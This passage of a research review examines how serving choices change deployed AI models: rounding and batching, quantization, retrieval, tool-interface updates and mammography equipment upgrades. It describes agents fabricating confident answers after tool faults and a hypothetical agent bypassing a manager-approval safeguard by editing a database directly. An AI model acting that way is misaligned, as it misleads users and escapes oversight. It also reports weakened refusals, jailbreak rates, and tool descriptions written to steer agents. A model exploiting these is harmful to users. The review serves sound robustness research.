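A rounding difference usually has no visible effect, because the best token scores well above the others. But it can decide between two tokens with nearly equal scores. Neighboring BF16 values between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so one rounding step can reverse the order of two scores that close together or make them equal. Serving programs don't all break ties the same way. Pape and colleagues found that the standard software picks the tied token with the lowest ID, while LMDeploy, an alternative, picks whichever one its parallel search happens to return.

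Once a token changes, the model chooses the next one based on different text. A math solution that begins "Factor the expression" will continue differently from one that begins "Expand the expression", and the two may never converge. Similarly, a changed first token could turn a refusal into compliance if the model was almost equally likely to open with "Sure".

Thinking Machines also wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page by Morph, a company that sells AI code editing, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs with ordinary kernels and one with the new kernels. It also reports that the new kernels reduce speed by about 34%.

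*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that the new kernels don't remove differences between chip designs. It also summarizes a study in which Yuan and colleagues ran models in 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With greedy decoding in BF16, accuracy on a 2024 math competition with only 30 problems varied by up to 9%, or about three answers, and the length of the answers varied by up to 9,000 tokens. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, diverged on practically every problem within about 100 tokens.

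### Different words, and sometimes different answers

A changed output is often as correct as the original. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that switching a Qwen model to another serving program changed about 52% of its outputs, while repeating a run on the same program changed 0.86%. Turning on prefix caching, which reuses earlier computations to save time, also changed about half of the outputs. Between 1.1% and 2.0% of answers went from right to wrong, but about as many improved, so average accuracy hardly changed.

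Pape and colleagues found much larger differences in accuracy between serving programs, but the largest were not mainly due to rounding. The small DeepSeek model solved 78.5% of the GSM8K problems on the standard software and 61.9% on Ollama. Besides adding the extra marker, Ollama by default penalized the model for repeating tokens, which interferes with calculations that must reuse the same numbers. Removing the penalty alone raised the score by 11.7 points. By contrast, Qwen3 30B's scores on the same problems varied by only 0.09 points across all the programs.

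When the researchers switched off individual speed optimizations, scores usually moved by a few points at most, and in no consistent direction. For example, disabling prefix caching raised the DeepSeek model's score on a 198-question science test by 3.5 points on Ollama and lowered it by half a point (one question) on another program.

In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) likewise found that the effect depends on the model. They tested three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on six benchmarks, using five programs to run them. With greedy decoding, Gemma's average scores stayed within one point of those from the standard software, whichever program was used. Llama's shifted by about five points under LangChain, which used the same weights and underlying engine as the standard software and differed only in how it handled the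 prompt. With every program on its default settings, the choice of program accounted for roughly 39% of the variability in scores. The differences were larger on tests of factual knowledge than on tests of social bias, which were the study's closest measure of safety.

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) provides the best evidence on refusals. In the first of its four experiments, three small models received the same prompts at different batch sizes. Automatic scoring overstated how often safety outcomes changed. It recorded changes in 0.51% of safety tests and 0.14% of ability tests, but when Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent changes, only 17 were genuine. In most of the others, the model had refused both times in different words. The corrected rate for safety tests was about 0.16%, close to the rate for ability tests.

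A larger experiment with 15 models found no general tendency for safety to suffer more than ability. Between zero and 2.39% of safety results changed, depending on the model, and changes toward refusal outnumbered changes toward compliance by 159 to 81. These counts come from automatic scoring, which had been wrong about most of the cases Kadadekar checked by hand, so they are probably too high. The models whose wording changed most with batch size were also the ones whose refusals changed most. This may be the most useful finding, because changes in wording are easy to measure.

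Kadadekar also tested whether rounding was the cause. On 55 prompts already known to be unstable, ordinary vLLM software changed 22 results, but it changed none when run with kernels that keep the same order of addition at every batch size. This is strong evidence about the mechanism on that chip and software, though not about how often the problem occurs.

The choice of serving program can have a bigger effect than batch size. Pape and colleagues report that the DeepSeek model's vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, varied by 8.9 points between programs. The extra marker and the repetition penalty lowered this same model's accuracy, so hidden settings may explain much of the gap in vulnerability too.

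### Is a compressed copy the same model?

Hosts also save money by storing the weights less precisely. Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small set of values. A 4-bit copy uses 16 values and takes up about a quarter of the original space. This doesn't strictly follow the rule that the weights stay fixed, because the stored numbers change. But the model isn't retrained, and anyone with the weights can make a quantized copy with a single command, so in practice quantization is often another serving decision.

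People disagree about whether a compressed copy is still the same model. Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, argues that for safety purposes it isn't. Developers test the model at full precision, users talk to the compressed copy, and hardly anyone checks whether the test results still apply. The definition proposed by Sun and colleagues supports this view, since it identifies a model partly by its trained parameters. But the copy has the same training and architecture and is usually almost as capable, so calling it the same model is reasonable if someone cares only about capability.

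Refusals can change a lot while capability stays the same. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and number format, covering six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine of them, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points while a measure of text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, so a company that checked only quality might well have approved all nine. The worst was a copy of Llama 3.2 1B made with GPTQ, a popular 4-bit method.

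Compression does not always weaken a model's guardrails, so *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) goes too far in concluding that it "systematically degrades guardrails". *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that Gemma 7B gave safe answers to 92.9% of a set of harmful prompts at full precision, and to between 92.4% and 93.7% in four compressed versions. A fifth compressed version was broken, and 99.8% of its outputs were invalid. It gave no unsafe answers, so a test that counted only unsafe answers would have ranked it the safest.

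*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026), the most careful study so far, found changes in both directions. Kaya registered most of the tests in advance and compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit copies. In one test, Kaya gave the models 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already supplied. Qwen2.5 3B then produced harmful content for 18.0% of the requests at full precision and 24.2% at 4 bits, according to an automatic judge. Kaya's own labels gave a larger increase of 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error (6 to 33 points). The other two models showed no significant change.

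In the second test, the models answered 400 jailbreak prompts without any help. The 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of them, compared with 45.0% for the original. Its refusal rate on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak was also 5.7 percentage points higher, so it hadn't become better at recognizing harmful requests.

Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of that size would have done the same, by shuffling the rounding errors from quantization among the weights or replacing them with random noise of equal size. The effects went in both directions and averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors tended to reverse the original effect, and doubling them made it larger. The change in refusals therefore came from the particular pattern of errors in that copy. Halving the errors left a standard measure of Llama's language ability almost unchanged,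 but the model still complied with 5.8 points fewer jailbreaks.

This may explain why published results disagree about the same model and method. Kadadekar's GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B refused harmful requests 20.9 percentage points less often than the original, while Kaya's GPTQ copy complied with jailbreaks 5.2 points less often. They tested different copies with different prompts. Both researchers found only small changes with Q4_K_M, a llama.cpp format that uses about 5 bits per weight, although one of Kadadekar's six copies in that format failed a wider set of checks.

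Claims about refusals are best tested on each copy separately. Copies with 8 bits per weight look safer on present evidence. In Kaya's tests, these copies worded most replies differently from the original, and the judged outcome changed for 3% to 10% of prompts. But the changes in each direction nearly canceled out, and no overall rate moved significantly after correction for the number of tests. A single prompt that the original refuses and the copy answers therefore proves very little.

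All of these experiments concern ordinary changes, although attackers can also exploit the same layers on purpose.

### From the laboratory to a live service

To isolate one cause, researchers have to remove much of what happens in a live service. In their main experiment, Pape and colleagues processed one request at a time on one type of chip with fixed software versions. A commercial host handles many requests at once, may route them to different machines and can update its software at any time. A new release might change the kernels, the template code and the default settings together, and there is no reason to expect the combined effect to equal the sum of the separate effects.

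The models tested are also unrepresentative. Most had around 30 billion parameters or fewer, and those in the refusal experiments were generally much smaller. Zheng and colleagues found that stronger models handled odd tokenizations better, which is some reason to expect larger models to be more robust. But only the developer or a host with access to the weights could check this for the leading commercial models, because the test requires running the weights on different software.

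Kadadekar treats the results as evidence of sensitivity, not as an estimate of how often deployed systems cause harm. The finding that changes in batch size alter 0.16% of refusal decisions comes from a particular set of test prompts and three small models, so it does not necessarily mean that a million harmful requests to a deployed service would produce 1,600 altered decisions. Real users ask for different things, some in long conversations, and a separate safeguard classifier may block an answer that the model should have refused.

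Researchers may not know what they have tested, even on their own servers. One of Kadadekar's batching experiments examined whether the content of other people's requests affects whether a model refuses a request. It found no overall effect, but Kadadekar could confirm that the requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases, and the experiment could have missed any overall effect smaller than 4.7 points.

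Published safety scores are hard to match to a live service partly because researchers often don't record the serving software. Pape and colleagues examined 2,257 conference papers that used locally run models but provided no code, and only 36% named it. A host checking whether a published refusal rate applies to its own setup would often have no record of the original software to compare.

Experiments can test only the changes their designers think of, such as a missing marker or a larger batch. Live services have also had compiler and sampling faults that nobody anticipated.

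## Experiments on retrieval indices and tool interfaces

Changes to retrieval and tools affect which facts a model sees and what happens when it acts, whereas a new tokenizer or chat template changes the form in which the model receives a request.

### How retrieval works, and how it can go wrong

To build a retrieval index, software splits the documents into passages short enough to fit in a prompt. An embedding model, which is separate from the language model, turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the software finds the stored vectors nearest to it. A common measure of nearness is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The harness then pastes the passages with the nearest vectors into the prompt, usually with an instruction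 to base the answer on them.

Every part of a retrieval system can change. A new rule for splitting documents might separate a vacation policy from the sentence that limits it to full-time staff. A faster search setting might miss the best passage, and an operator might reword the instruction to the model. The documents also change, and sometimes outsiders write them, as with the user posts that xAI's Grok reads.

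The embedding model can also change, and here a mistake is especially hard to see. Suppose an index holds two passages, which the old embedding model encoded as follows:

- Vacation policy: (0.96, 0.28)
- Salary bands: (0.28, 0.96)

The old model encodes a question about vacation days as (1, 0). That vector's dot product is 0.96 with the vacation policy (1 × 0.96 + 0 × 0.28) and 0.28 with the salary bands, so the search finds the right passage.

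An engineer then installs a new embedding model that represents the same meanings with the two numbers swapped, so the question becomes (0, 1). If the engineer also re-encodes the documents, the vacation policy becomes (0.28, 0.96) and still scores 0.96. But if the engineer keeps the old document vectors, the question scores 0.28 with the vacation policy and 0.96 with the salary bands, and the assistant gets the wrong passage.

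The search reports no error because both models produce vectors of two numbers, so it can still compute the dot product. The top score is also unchanged, so an alarm for low scores would not go off. A new model that produced three numbers would have been safer, because the dot product would be undefined and the search would fail. Real vectors are much longer, and two models' numbers rarely correspond this neatly, so a real mismatch would more likely return an arbitrary mix of passages.

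The database may not catch mismatched embedding versions either. *When the Bill Falls* (2026) notes that vector databases treat the embedding model as fixed. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) reports that new embeddings may be incompatible with old ones, and that moving every dependent system to the new ones often takes months or even quarters. Someone could pair the wrong versions during that time.

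One remedy is to translate new question vectors into the old format. *Drift-Adapter* (2025) encodes a sample of documents with both the old and new models, then trains a function g to minimize the average of |g(new vector) − old vector|². In the example above, g would only need to swap the two numbers back. According to *When the Bill Falls*, this method finds 95% to 99% as many of the right passages as re-encoding every document would.

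### Refusals after a search

Turning on retrieval can weaken a model's refusals even when the documents are harmless. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with the five most relevant paragraphs from English Wikipedia. They found the paragraphs by keyword search, without an embedding model. Eight models gave a much larger share of unsafe answers with the documents, according to an automatic judge. For Llama 3 8B, the share rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

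Only 5.3% of the searches returned a paragraph that contained a harmful answer, such as an account of historic malware. The table shows the share of unsafe answers from six of the models, with a separate column for these searches.

| Model | No documents | Harmless documents only | At least one harmful document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
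| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Harmful documents were more dangerous but so rare that 82% of Llama 3 8B's unsafe answers followed harmless documents. Gemma's apparent resistance to harmful requests is misleading because the model was bad at using documents. When the researchers gave it ordinary questions along with documents that contained the answers, it was right only 42.5% of the time and refused 22.2% of the questions.

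An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that the model gave when supplied with harmless documents. Sometimes the model used innocent information for a harmful purpose, for example by turning a passage about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In other cases it added dangerous details from its own training, despite an instruction to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training carries over poorly to summarizing sources. However, the prompt with documents also contains a different instruction, so their comparison changes two things at once.

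Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, found a similar effect, which they call "safety degradation" (earlier "safety devolution"), in agents that decide for themselves when to search. Qwen2.5 3B refused 96% of one set of harmful requests without search and 68% with access to Wikipedia. With access to the open web, it refused 55% in one harness and 82% in another. Both harnesses used the same search engine, so the software around the search seems to matter a lot. GPT-4o mini's refusals fell less, from 96% to between 85% and 89%.

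In a follow-up with Llama 3.2 3B, a single document was enough to lower refusals, and more accurate searches made little further difference. Yu and colleagues suggest that the documents lead a model to treat its task as summarizing rather than judging, or that instructions to fetch and answer outweigh its safety rules. Adding ethics reminders to the prompts usually helped but rarely restored refusals to their original level.

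The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that agents with search are often less safe than "uncensored" models, which are altered to remove their refusals. The paper's results support this mainly for bias. On both sets of harmful requests, every agent refused more often than the uncensored version of the same model.

Later work suggests that the effect of harmless documents depends on the model. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) gave five open models 346 harmful questions with documents that contained the answer, documents on the same topic that did not, or documents on unrelated subjects such as arboretums. All five models were least safe when the documents contained the answer. When the documents were on topic but lacked the answer, three models gave harmful answers at roughly their normal rate or below it, and Phi-4's rate rose slightly. Only Qwen2.5 7B became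 clearly less safe. In one case, it wrote that the documents lacked the requested information about dispersing a chemical agent and then answered anyway.

Unrelated documents made every model safer, which suggests that a longer prompt alone doesn't weaken refusals. But the models often declined only because they couldn't find the answer in the documents. An embedding mismatch that filled prompts with irrelevant passages might therefore improve an assistant's score on a refusal test while making the assistant far worse at ordinary work.

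The results in *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) may largely agree with the previous study once the Qwen2.5 models are set aside, although the averages for all models seem to contradict it. The researchers gave eight open models real web pages and scored their answers to harmful requests from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average score was 1.80 without a page and 2.66 with a relevant one. Even pages that warned against the behavior raised it to 2.25, while it was 1.72 with off-topic pages. Half of the models were versions of Qwen2.5, and the three smallest of those had the largest increases from the warning pages. Those pages raised the average by 0.45 points across all eight models, but by only 0.20 among the four that were not Qwen2.5.

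The scores of leading commercial models changed less. Warning pages raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model by less than 0.1, though Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose by 0.61. The small effect on Claude fits An and colleagues' results, but all of these models are now old. Companies' terms of use discourage outsiders from repeating such tests, so Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models.

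The order of steps also matters. With the same page and tool, the open models' average score fell from 2.66 to 2.44 when they fetched the page before receiving the harmful request. A harness update that only rearranged these steps could change how often a model refuses.

Nawal and colleagues found no complete fix. Replacing pages with summaries still left scores 0.58 above the level without retrieval. A safeguard classifier that checked the answers let through harmful ones in 5.1% of cases with retrieval and 3.6% without, but its false-positive rate was 21% to 25%. Training may work better. *SafeSearch* (2025) reports that its training method made small search agents produce over 90% fewer harmful outputs than agents trained only for usefulness. This method changes the weights, so operators who only rent access to a model can't use it. Operators also have to watch for retrieved text that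 makes a model refuse harmless requests, a problem that *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) studies.

### Four ways a tool can change

A model can see changes to a tool's name, description or arguments before it calls the tool. It can detect a change in the format or units of the result only after the call, and it may never detect a change in the tool's effect on the world.

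Small changes to a tool's description can determine whether a model picks it. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, offered models two tools that did the same thing, but added a sentence to one description saying the tool was the most effective for its purpose and "should be called whenever possible". GPT-4.1 used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. Qwen2.5 7B showed a similar preference. A claim that the tool was "actively maintained" had a strong effect on GPT-4.1 and a weaker one on Qwen.

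Even the order of the list affects which tool a model uses. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, while Qwen never used the second correctly. The choice was harmless in this experiment because the tools were interchangeable, but it would matter if one of them sent personal data to another company.

Tools change often in practice. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, traced the published versions of 515 tool servers and found that 54.6% of the original tools had since changed or disappeared. They used an AI model to apply up to five rounds of realistic updates to 123 servers, preserving the tools' original functions, and tested agents on 201 tasks. GPT-5.4's average score fell from 7.23 to 6.24 on a ten-point scale. Adding a tool or rewriting a description hurt performance much more than removing a tool.

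One failure began with a seemingly helpful edit to a tool description. An agent had to list morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. Before the edit, it searched by city and found them all. The updated description mentioned that another tool could look up station codes, so the agent looked them up, searched between just two stations and missed the other trains. Its score fell from 10 to 5, although every call was valid.

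Liu and colleagues also tested real versions of 50 servers, and the agents did worse on the old versions than on the current ones (6.63 against 7.56 for GPT-5.4). The researchers read the results as confirmation that updates cause these problems, but the real updates may have helped, or the tasks may have suited the current tools.

Changes to arguments are usually easier to catch, because a call that uses an old name doesn't match the tool's new definition. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) renamed arguments, left outdated examples in descriptions and added similar-looking tools. Of 200 tasks, Qwen3.5 9B then failed 45 that it had previously got right. All 45 failures involved an invalid or incomplete call, which software could detect by checking it against the current definition. When the software listed the errors and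 asked the model to try again, the model fixed 33. Simply repeating the request helped very little.

No such check will catch a result that has the right form but the wrong meaning. Suppose the vacation tool starts to report an employee's remaining leave in hours instead of days. For someone with a day and a half left, the tool used to return 1.5 and now returns 12. Both numbers are valid and plausible, so the assistant tells the employee that they have 12 days left.

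Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested how often agents notice faulty tool results. Six models worked through 24 tasks in simulated environments such as a travel-booking system. In each faulty run, one tool call returned either an explicit error or a false but well-formed value, such as a number that was 20% to 60% off. The agents treated explicit errors as a problem in 91.3% of cases and false values in 58.8%. Some of the detected false values were probably lucky guesses, since agents also reported problems in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked.

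The false values mostly affected what the agents told the user and rarely changed what they did in the simulation. An agent that misses a false value is not necessarily careless. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that later calls may reveal the true value in time, too late or never.

### When the same call does something worse

A tool's effect can change while its name, description, arguments and results all stay the same. Suppose the company's assistant also deletes old files with a tool called `delete_folder`. The tool has an optional setting, `permanent`, which is false by default, so deleted folders spend 30 days in a recycle bin. To save storage, the tool's owner changes the default to true and forgets to update the description. When the model makes the same call as before, `delete_folder("drafts")`, the tool returns the same success message but now deletes the folder permanently.

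If the assistant picks the wrong folder in 1% of 2,000 deletions a month, it makes 20 mistakes a month both before and after the change. Staff could undo all 20 before the change but none afterwards. In the earlier notation, only D has changed, so a test that compares the model's calls before and after will find no difference. The model might well have requested confirmation before a permanent deletion, but nothing in its input showed that this one was permanent.

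The experiments on changing tools did not test how agents respond when a tool becomes more dangerous. Chattopadhyay and colleagues kept the tools' function fixed, and the updates in *MCPEvol-Bench* were meant to preserve it. Kraishan's false values left the simulated environment in the same state as a correct call would have. We therefore know much more about how agents handle a renamed argument than about how they handle a more dangerous tool. Contract tests should check the tool itself for that kind of change.

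### Do more capable agents cope better?

More capable agents cope better with some changes, but an agent's skill with the original tools poorly predicts how well it will handle updated ones. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 started with almost the same score. After the updates, Opus had lost about 5% and the other two about 14%. The weakest models' scores barely changed because they were low from the start.

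Kraishan also compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often but were 10.4 points more likely to try something different afterwards. Both groups completed the tasks about equally often. The difference in noticing was clearest for Qwen, and all six models are older or smaller than the leading models of late 2026, so the results may not hold for today's best agents.

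Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, found that preventing agents from reasoning step by step raised the share of runs that ended in a confident wrong answer by 8.3 percentage points. This seems to contradict Kraishan's result, but the two are compatible because Kraishan compared models with different training, while Kaynar and colleagues took reasoning away from the same agents. Step-by-step reasoning may help a given agent without making a reasoning model the safer choice.

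When Kraishan instructed two models to check every result, they missed about as many false values as they did without the instruction. Kaynar and colleagues had more success with a separate monitor that compared the agent's claims with what the tools had returned. The monitor raised correct recoveries from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs and cut confident fabrications from 17.3% to 10.8%.

An agent that does notice a fault may cause new problems while working around it. If the vacation tool books Friday but its reply gets lost, an agent that tries again could use up two days of leave. In Kraishan's trials, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row after 12.5% to 22.2% of faults, depending on the type. Such repeats are harmless for a search but not for a payment. The harness can make agents more likely to keep retrying. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) found that two small models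 were much less likely to give up on a call that could not succeed when the error appeared outside the usual tool message and came with no guidance.

A missing tool creates a different risk, that the agent will bypass a safeguard. If the booking tool disappears but the agent can still edit the personnel database, it might enter the leave directly, without the manager's approval. A benchmark that scores only the final state, as Kraishan's measure of recovery does, could count this as a success. An agent with long-term memory might then store the workaround and reuse it after the tool returns. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) warns that interface updates invalidate stored methods of this kind, and that few systems track which version of a tool a memory refers to.

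Tool owners can make faults easier to handle by making them obvious. Kaynar and colleagues found that agents usually admitted failure after outright denials, but partial data led to fabrication in up to 38% of runs. The owner of delete_folder could have made "permanent" a required setting instead of changing its default. Every old call would have failed with an error, and the model would have had to choose a value, though possibly the wrong one.

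## Medical imaging before and after equipment changes

Hospitals keep the images they take and later learn which patients were ill. Researchers can therefore run an unchanged AI model on stored images from before and after an equipment change and compare the results. In most experiments on prompts and tools, researchers chose the change themselves, but in these studies a hospital made it, usually for reasons unrelated to AI.

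### A software update in Scotland

The clearest example comes from breast screening in north-east Scotland. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) tested Mia, a commercial AI product from Kheiron Medical Technologies in London that reads mammograms. They used 55,916 screens of women aged about 50 to 70, taken between April 2016 and March 2019 on five Hologic Selenia Dimensions machines. The study was retrospective, so Mia's results did not affect which patients were recalled. The researchers used the same version of Mia throughout.

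Mia gives each woman a score between 0 and 1, and Kheiron's preset threshold for recall was 0.1117. At that threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the screening service had actually recalled 5.0%. Mia's scores still separated cancers from healthy breasts well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.95, but the threshold was too low for these images. Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on images from four manufacturers, including Hologic, but had never evaluated it on this Hologic model.

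The researchers gave Kheiron 16,204 of the screens, which the company used to calculate a new threshold of 0.2938. This solved one problem, but when the researchers plotted Mia's recall rate month by month, they found that it had jumped abruptly on four of the five machines, on a different date for each. From the image headers, they found that the jumps coincided with an update of the machines' own software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

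| | Machine software 1.7 | Machine software 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's monthly recall rate | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| First human reader's monthly recall rate | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |
| First human reader's sensitivity | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| First human reader's specificity | 95.1% | 95.6% |

A change in patients is unlikely to explain the jump, even though different women were screened before and after the update. The researchers estimated that the updates took place in September 2016 and in February, March and May 2019, whereas a change in the local population or in screening policy would probably have affected all the machines at once. The human reader's results also barely changed, as expected if the patients were similar. One weakness is that three of the four updates came near or after the end of the three-year period, so most of the post-update screens in the main dataset must have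 come from a single machine.

The update contained several enhancements that may have altered the images, but the study does not establish which of them affected Mia. Human readers performed as well on the new images as on the old ones, so a hospital that checked only its radiologists' performance would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

Kheiron then set separate thresholds, 0.2712 for images from version 1.7 and 0.4319 for images from version 1.8, each near the point where sensitivity equals specificity. The researchers tested these thresholds on 45,444 screens not used for calibration. Mia's recall rate was 13.0%, and it flagged 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had found. The first human reader had recalled 5.4% of the women and flagged 261 of the cancers. The difference in sensitivity was not statistically significant. Mia also flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers, which doctors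 diagnose between screening rounds. Mia's recall rate still exceeds the 9% allowed under British screening standards, and Kheiron recommends that clinics use it together with human readers.

A clinic using Mia live would have struggled to make this correction quickly. The researchers set the threshold for version 1.8 using 6,341 screens, 97 of them with cancer. They had to add 35 cancers from one machine to reach 97, and they had to count women as healthy without the usual three-year follow-up. Screening in the region found about 150 cancers a year across all five machines, so a clinic starting from nothing would need almost eight months to collect 97, and longer if only one machine had changed.

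The study tested one product at one center, and most patients were white. Kheiron employees co-wrote the study and calculated the thresholds, but academic researchers analyzed the results in a secure system that the company could not access. De Vries and colleagues call for independent checks of whether the new thresholds work on the same machines at other centers.

### Other products and other machines

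A second AI product had trouble with the same Hologic model. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system on stored images of 115,973 women from five English screening services. The system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on the newer Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those imaged on an older Hologic model, the Lorad Selenia. Results were otherwise much the same across Hologic, GE and Siemens equipment. In this case, buying the same manufacturer's next model was riskier than changing manufacturer, although a hospital might reasonably assume the reverse.

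Scores can also shift downward. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran ProFound AI, a commercial product, on 22,673 mammograms from three devices in a Swiss screening program. The product scores each examination from 0 to 100. The median score was 10 on the Siemens device, 8 on the GE and 3 on the Philips. After the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and several other traits, scores on the Philips device were still about 10 points lower on average.

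With a single threshold of 23 for all three devices, the software flagged 23.5% of the Siemens examinations, 22.7% of the GE examinations and 5.0% of the Philips examinations. It caught 90.5% of the cancers on each of the Siemens and GE devices but 65.7% on the Philips device. Two radiologists reading the same Philips images had caught 94.3%. The supplier had licensed the software for all three devices, and neither the screening program nor its radiologists initially knew about the difference.

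Separate thresholds only partly solved the problem. With a threshold of 16 for the Philips device, the software caught 77.1% of the cancers there but still missed 8 of the 33 that radiologists had found at screening. The Scottish problem was mainly a misplaced threshold, but on the Philips images the software also seems to have been worse at telling cancers from healthy breasts, which no threshold can fix. Blum and colleagues conclude that screening programs may have to stop using an AI product on certain devices.

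The researchers suspect that the software had seen too few Philips images in training, because an executive at the company that makes it told them that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic devices. They could not rule out other causes, such as differences in image processing. The Philips group included only 35 cancers, and they set and tested the thresholds on the same images, which tends to make them look better than they are.

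Both studies compare different machines, and therefore different women, instead of following one machine through an upgrade, so they are weaker evidence about cause than the Scottish study. They do show that the problem is not limited to Mia.

### Correcting the scores without diagnoses

A clinic could recover much faster from an upgrade if it did not have to wait for diagnoses. Roschewitz and colleagues developed a method for this, which they call Unsupervised Prediction Alignment. It assumes that a new machine shifts the scores but leaves them in roughly the right order, and that the patients are much the same as before. The method works as follows:

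1. Collect the model's scores for a set of patients from the old machine, for which the threshold is known to work. This is the reference set.
2. Run the model on a set of recent patients from the new machine and collect those scores too. Nobody needs to know which of these patients are ill.
3. For each new score, find its rank among the scores from the new machine.
4. Replace it with the score that has the same rank in the reference set, and compare the result with the old threshold.

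If F(new) gives the share of patients on the new machine who score at or below s, and F(ref) does the same for the reference set, then:

aligned score = F(ref)⁻¹(F(new)(s))

Suppose a score of 0.60 is higher than 90% of scores on the new machine, and a score of 0.45 is higher than 90% of scores on the old one. The method converts 0.60 to 0.45. It joins the known points with straight lines, so it can also convert scores that were not in either set.

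The researchers tested the method on a standard image-recognition network they had trained for the study, not on Mia. They set its threshold using images from a Hologic machine (scanner A), then tried it on images from three other machines. They measured the results with Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), on which a perfect test scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.

| New scanner | Country | Before alignment | After alignment |
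|---|---|---|---|
| B (IMS Giotto) | Hungary | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| C (Siemens) | UK | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| D (GE) | UK | 0.644 | 0.640 |

Alignment more than doubled the index on scanner B but did not improve it on scanners C and D. On all three scanners, it largely restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity, which the index does not measure. A model with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity has the same index, 0.6, as a model with 80% for both, but the difference may matter a great deal to a clinic. The index rose on scanner B because the scores there had moved so far that the old threshold was also giving a much worse result overall.

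Scanner B was the only one of the three in Hungary, so its images differed from the reference set in both machine and country. The largest improvement in the table therefore cannot be attributed to the machine alone.

Roschewitz and colleagues also simulated changes over time, starting with about 250 patients a week. In one simulation a new scanner gradually replaced an old one, and in another the two ended up sharing the work equally. In a third, they imitated a software update by sharpening every image from a certain week onward. Without alignment, each change upset the balance between sensitivity and specificity. The method restored it by recalculating the conversion every week, separately for each scanner, from the previous two weeks of patients. In the first week after a sudden update, the correction is therefore based entirely on old images, and it is not based entirely on new ones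 until the third week.

The method needs little data. About 250 patients from the new machine were enough to recover the balance, and results were stable with 500, alongside 1,000 from the old machine. Many screening sites see 500 women within days. By comparison, the Scottish team needed thousands of screens with known outcomes, but these papers don't show that alignment would have corrected for the Scottish update, which may have changed more than sharpness.

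Unlike moving the threshold, alignment also keeps the meaning of each score the same across devices, so radiologists would not have to remember which machine took an image. Blum and colleagues worry that radiologists who read images from several devices will misinterpret a score of 20 if it is ordinary on one device and alarming on another.

Kheiron has a commercial interest in such a method. It is the first affiliation listed on the paper, and co-author Joe Yearsley calculated the thresholds in the Scottish study while working for the company. But the team published its code and the model's anonymized outputs, so others can check the calculations.

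### When alignment hides a real change

The method's main weakness is that it forces the new scores to have the same distribution as the old ones, so the share of patients above the threshold always returns to what it was. If more patients really are ill, the method lowers their scores as if an equipment fault had raised them.

The hypothetical screening model from the theory section recalled 11% of women and caught 89% of cancers when 1% of the women had cancer. Suppose the clinic begins to accept women whose doctors have found a lump, and the share with cancer rises to 10%. The machine has not changed, so without alignment the model would still catch 89% of cancers, and its recall rate would rise to 18%. Alignment would bring the recall rate back to 11%, which would look normal, but the model would then catch only 77% of cancers.

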